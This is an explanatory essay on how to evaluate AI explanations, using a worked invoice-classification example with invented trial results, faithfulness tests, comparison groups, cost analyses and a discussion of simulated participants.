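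The clerks also need to know how bad each kind of mistake is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Participants therefore need to be told the available actions, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state and the payoffs. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in decisions people made with AI predictions, only 10 provided all this information in at least one condition.

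One of their examples is a choice about booking a flight that may be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If p is the probability of a delay, the two choices are equally good when:

0.5(1 − p) − p = −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p

This gives a p of about 0.36, so someone who knows the scores should turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay. Someone who doesn't know them might sensibly book it, since it will probably leave on time, but the researcher would record that choice as a mistake. For the same reason, Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same scores to pay participants and to analyse their decisions.

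Other readers need other payoffs. The electrician, for example, wants to know what to do next. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose a score for explanations that recommend an action:

usefulness = average of (whether the person follows the advice × the benefit if they do)

Suppose 80% of refused applicants act on a letter like the one about income, and none of them gets a loan as a result. The letter scores 0. If only half act on a letter like the one about the card balance, but 90% of them then get a loan, that letter scores 0.45.

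### What readers do without the explanation

Each clerk should choose a category herself before she sees the AI's, because agreement alone doesn't show that she followed it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues use people's first answers to define two measures:

relative AI reliance = times people switched to the AI's right answer / times they started out wrong and the AI was right

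relative self-reliance = times people kept their own right answer / times they started out right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the AI is right about 100 invoices, and the clerks' first answers are wrong on 40 of them. If they switch to the AI's answer on 30 of those 40, relative AI reliance is 75%. Suppose the AI is wrong about another 100 invoices, and the clerks' first answers are right on 60 of them. If they keep their answer on 36 of those 60, relative self-reliance is 60%. A perfect score on both measures would mean that the clerks switched every time only the AI was right and kept their answer every time only they were right.

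Guo and colleagues point out that a researcher can also use the first answers to calculate a benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining people's own judgement with the AI's.

These measures miss cases where the clerk and the AI both start out wrong and the explanation makes her notice. Asking for a first answer may also change how people use the explanation. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the harm from showing a formula disappeared when people estimated the price before seeing the model. If clerks will normally see the AI's category straight away, the evaluator should also run the trial with some clerks who skip the first answer.

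### Faithfulness on the same invoices

Next, the evaluator finds out which facts determined the AI's category for each invoice. She changes one fact at a time, such as the supplier's name, the item, the amount or the date, and runs the AI 30 times on each version. By Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds, a fact counts as a cause if changing it shifts how often the AI chooses that category by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the shift is at most 15. No reader takes part, so a persuasive style cannot affect the result.

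Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a language model to explain its answer can change the answer, so the evaluator should record the category before asking for an explanation. Some runs should contain only a trivial edit, such as a missing comma, to show how much the answers vary when nothing important has changed.

She should run these tests on the invoices that the clerks will see, because a method that is accurate on average may be wrong about those. Other signs of quality can't replace these tests. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one way of training models to use the right evidence made them rely less on a misleading shortcut but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations.

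### Four versions of each explanation

In ordinary use, a more faithful explanation may also be clearer or more convincing, so a simple comparison cannot show which property made the difference. The evaluator can separate these properties by writing four versions of each explanation.

Suppose the AI has put a €1,900 coffee machine under "stationery". Changing the supplier's name usually changes the category, but changing the item rarely does.

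| | Plain | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Most influence: supplier name. Little influence: item ordered. Result: stationery." | "This comes from Harbour Office Supplies, a stationery firm, which settled the category. The item itself mattered little." |
| Unfaithful | "Most influence: item ordered. Little influence: supplier name. Result: stationery." | "This is something for everyday use around the office, which settled the category. The supplier's name mattered little." |

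Everything in these texts about the invoice is true, and the unfaithful versions are wrong only about the AI. A faithful version could help the clerk because she would learn from it that the AI relied on the supplier's name, which is a reason to look at the item.

For the unfaithful versions, the evaluator should pick the stated cause at random from several facts that had no effect. If there were only two possible causes and these versions always named the wrong one, an observant clerk could learn to reverse them. The evaluator should also ask a separate group to rate how convincing the texts are, to check that the fluent versions are more convincing than the less fluent ones and that the faithful versions are no more convincing than the unfaithful ones. No clerk should see the same invoice twice.

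### Three comparison groups

Three more groups of clerks see no real explanation. One group sees only the AI's category, and its results show how much of any benefit comes from the answer itself.

Another group of participants sees the category and the AI's confidence as a percentage. A single number takes less work to produce and less time to read than an explanation, so an explanation that does no better is hard to justify. Hullman and colleagues say the phrase "the model's confidence" is too vague. Participants need to know that the percentage is the probability that the AI is right, given both the facts of the case and the answer it chose.

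The last group sees a dummy explanation, because people may do better just from believing they have help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even after the researchers told them to expect poor performance.

The choice of dummy explanation can change the result. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, and varied the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Generic text with no details of the case made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers. An explanation taken from a different case raised their rejection rate for correct answers by about 31 percentage points, presumably because it didn't fit the case being judged. People may react differently, but generic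 text seems closer to a true placebo.

### Wrong answers and what to record

If the AI is right 95% of the time and each clerk judges 20 invoices, she will see only one wrong category on average, which is far too few to show whether an explanation helps her catch mistakes. The evaluator should therefore use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues did, and tell the clerks that the numbers are equal. The clerks should also decide whether to accept each category rather than predict what the AI will say, because Buçinca and colleagues found that different explanations can work best for the two tasks.

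For each invoice, the evaluator records the decision, the time it took, and the clerk's estimate of the probability that the AI's category is right. Time matters because an explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the work is still useful. To encourage honest estimates, she can deduct a penalty from the clerk's pay:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the category is right and 0 if it is wrong. A clerk who believes the category has a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.21 if she states 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. Clerks' estimates also help explain poor decisions. If a clerk thinks a category is probably wrong but accepts it anyway, she understood the evidence but did not act on it.

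Helpfulness ratings come last and are a separate outcome. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, and that this trust does not show whether they follow the system at the right times.

### An invented result

Suppose each group judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and both kinds of mistake cost the clerks the same.

| What clerks see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
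|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70 | 50 | 60% | 20 points | – |
| Confidence score | 76 | 44 | 66% | 32 points | 3.1 |
| Dummy explanation | 74 | 54 | 60% | 20 points | 2.8 |
| Faithful, plain | 74 | 30 | 72% | 44 points | 3.2 |
| Faithful, fluent | 84 | 38 | 73% | 46 points | 4.1 |
| Unfaithful, plain | 72 | 54 | 59% | 18 points | 3.1 |
| Unfaithful, fluent | 90 | 74 | 58% | 16 points | 4.4 |

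The unfaithful, fluent explanation gets the highest rating and leads to the worst decisions. A department that chose explanations by survey ratings would pick it, and its clerks would make less accurate decisions than if they had seen no explanation.

Averaging across the four versions separates the effects of faithfulness and fluency. In this example, only faithfulness helps clerks tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination averages 45 points for the faithful versions and 17 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 28, but it averages 31 for both the fluent and the plain versions. Fluency does raise the clerks' overall acceptance from 57.5% to 71.5% and their average rating from 3.15 to 4.25.

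The confidence score alone improves discrimination by 12 points, half the 24-point improvement from the faithful, plain explanation. If confidence scores are already available, the explanation should get credit only for the other 12 points.

With so few judgements, small differences are unreliable. The 2-point gap in discrimination between the two faithful versions has a margin of error of about 17 points, even if every judgement is independent. The 28-point effect of faithfulness has a smaller margin, about 12 points, because it draws on all four groups. Reducing the 17-point margin to 5 would take about 12 times as many judgements.

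Percentage points also have a weakness as a measure of discrimination. When people accept nearly everything, the two acceptance rates are bound to be close together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, corrects for this:

discriminability = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Clerks who saw only the answer scored 0.52, and clerks who saw the unfaithful, fluent explanation scored 0.64, so the two groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The second group did worse because they had become too willing to accept answers.

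Cai and colleagues found this pattern in their AI judges. Plausible explanations made the judges reject wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 points, but average discriminability did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

### When the costs or the AI's accuracy change

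Now suppose the department finds that sending a correctly sorted invoice to the specialist wastes 4 minutes, while accepting a wrong category means 20 minutes of corrections at the end of the year. Suppose also that in normal use the AI is right 95% of the time instead of 50%. The table applies the same acceptance rates to 1,000 invoices and shows the time lost in units of 4 minutes, so rejecting a right answer counts as 1. The lowest total among the seven groups is in bold.

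| What clerks see | AI right 50%, equal costs | AI right 50%, accepting a wrong answer costs 5 | AI right 95%, equal costs | AI right 95%, accepting a wrong answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 400 | 1,400 | 310 | 410 |
| Confidence score | 340 | 1,220 | 250 | 338 |
| Dummy explanation | 400 | 1,480 | 274 | 382 |
| Faithful, plain | 280 | **880** | 262 | 322 |
| Faithful, fluent | **270** | 1,030 | 171 | **247** |
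| Unfaithful, plain | 410 | 1,490 | 293 | 401 |
| Unfaithful, fluent | 420 | 1,900 | **132** | 280 |
| *Accept every answer* | 500 | 2,500 | 50 | 250 |
| *Reject every answer* | 500 | 500 | 950 | 950 |

The unfaithful, fluent explanation goes from worst to best when the AI becomes reliable and accepting a wrong answer counts as much as rejecting a right one, even though the explanation is no more informative than before. There are so few wrong answers to catch that anything that makes people accept more answers looks good, and accepting every answer would be better still.

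The last two rows show policies that require no judgement from the clerk, and in two of the four columns one of them beats every group. An explanation can therefore be the best of those tested and still leave people worse off than a simple rule. In the last column, the faithful, fluent explanation only just beats accepting everything. Accepting a wrong answer there counts five times as much as rejecting a correct one, so rejecting an answer is justified only if it has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Clerks who saw this explanation would reject 183 answers, of which 31 (17%) would be wrong, just above that threshold.

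The department can use these recalculations to choose what to test next, but not as forecasts. The clerks made their decisions when half the answers were wrong and both mistakes cost the same, and they would probably have behaved differently under other conditions. The department should repeat the trial with the real costs and a realistic error rate before it decides. Meanwhile, the clerks' probability estimates are more useful than their decisions, because the evaluator can use them to work out what each clerk should have done under any set of costs.

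### Actionability as a standard

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose practical use as a standard for research into how AI models work. They call research actionable if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve some purpose beyond interpretability. Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness (how precisely the research specifies what to do) and validation (how good the evidence is that doing it works).

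A claim that explanations "could improve bookkeeping" is low on both concreteness and validation. "If the AI went by the supplier's name, check the item before accepting" is concrete, and a trial would validate it if clerks who followed this rule made mistakes that cost less. Orgad and colleagues also criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They want comparisons with simple alternatives. In the invoice trial, the confidence score is one such alternative.

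This standard does not replace a test of faithfulness. With a reliable AI and equal costs, the unfaithful, fluent explanation led to the fewest mistakes, so it would have passed a trial that measured only decisions. An auditor who then used it to find out why the AI had misfiled the coffee machine would be misled.

The researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. The paper by Orgad and colleagues contains a good example. In 2021, researchers described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory. Their work recommended no particular action, so a judge looking for immediate use would have marked it down, but it helped to inspire later methods for editing the facts a model has stored.

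Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory research is essential, and they do not ask every study to have an immediate use. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings allow people to do. They add that trying to use a finding is a good way to find out whether it is real or a by-product of the method. This is a reasonable answer, but if reviewers start to reward actionability, work without an obvious use may still become harder to publish. The objection is much weaker for explanations that people already act on, such as those in the invoice example.

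### When simulated readers can stand in for people

Seven groups of clerks are expensive, so an evaluator may want to use language models instead. Kenny and colleagues tested this by substituting 14 models for the participants in adapted versions of five studies of explanations. They measured how closely the models' rankings of the explanations matched those of the original participants, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Agreement averaged 0.65. It was highest for explanations of film recommendations (0.76) and lowest for people's willingness to follow advice after a refused loan (0.51).

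These figures are encouraging but weaker than they look. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and half of the possible orderings of three things score 0.5 or better. The researchers also left one text task out of their main results because the models did so well without explanations that they had little room to improve.

Kenny and colleagues explain that simulated readers can be wrong about every explanation and still rank two of them correctly, as long as the errors on the two differ by less than the real gap between them. Two thermometers that both read three degrees too high will still show which room is warmer. Suppose simulated readers overestimate discrimination by 15 points for plain explanations and by 5 for fluent ones. In the invoice trial, they would score the faithful, plain version at 59 and the faithful, fluent one at 51, which reverses the true order. But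 they would still score both far above the unfaithful versions.

Simulated readers are worse at predicting how often people rely on an AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used simulated users to repeat a study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulated user's reliance rates were off from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

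Simulated readers can also show effects that real people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, because the true benefit of an explanation is often close to zero.

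They conclude that simulated participants are suitable for exploring ideas and trying out a study's design, but that confirming a claim about people requires data from people. The evaluator could use simulated participants to find confusing instructions or discard weak explanations before recruiting clerks. She should not use them to estimate how many wrong answers clerks will accept, to choose between two similar explanations, or to claim that an explanation helps.

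She can also combine the two kinds of data. In its simplest form, the method that Hullman, Broska and colleagues call statistical calibration works like this:

estimate = simulated average on all cases + average (human − simulated) on the cases that both judged

For example, simulated clerks might accept 60% of 1,000 wrong answers. On a random 100 of those, they accept 62% while real clerks accept 48%. Subtracting that 14-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 46%. The real clerks' responses correct the bias, and the simulated ones can make the estimate more precise, though the gain is small if the models predict people's responses poorly.

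None of these limits applies if the actual reader is an AI, as in an automated audit. The evaluator should then test the same model that will do the job, because Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations that helped weak AI readers made strong ones less accurate.
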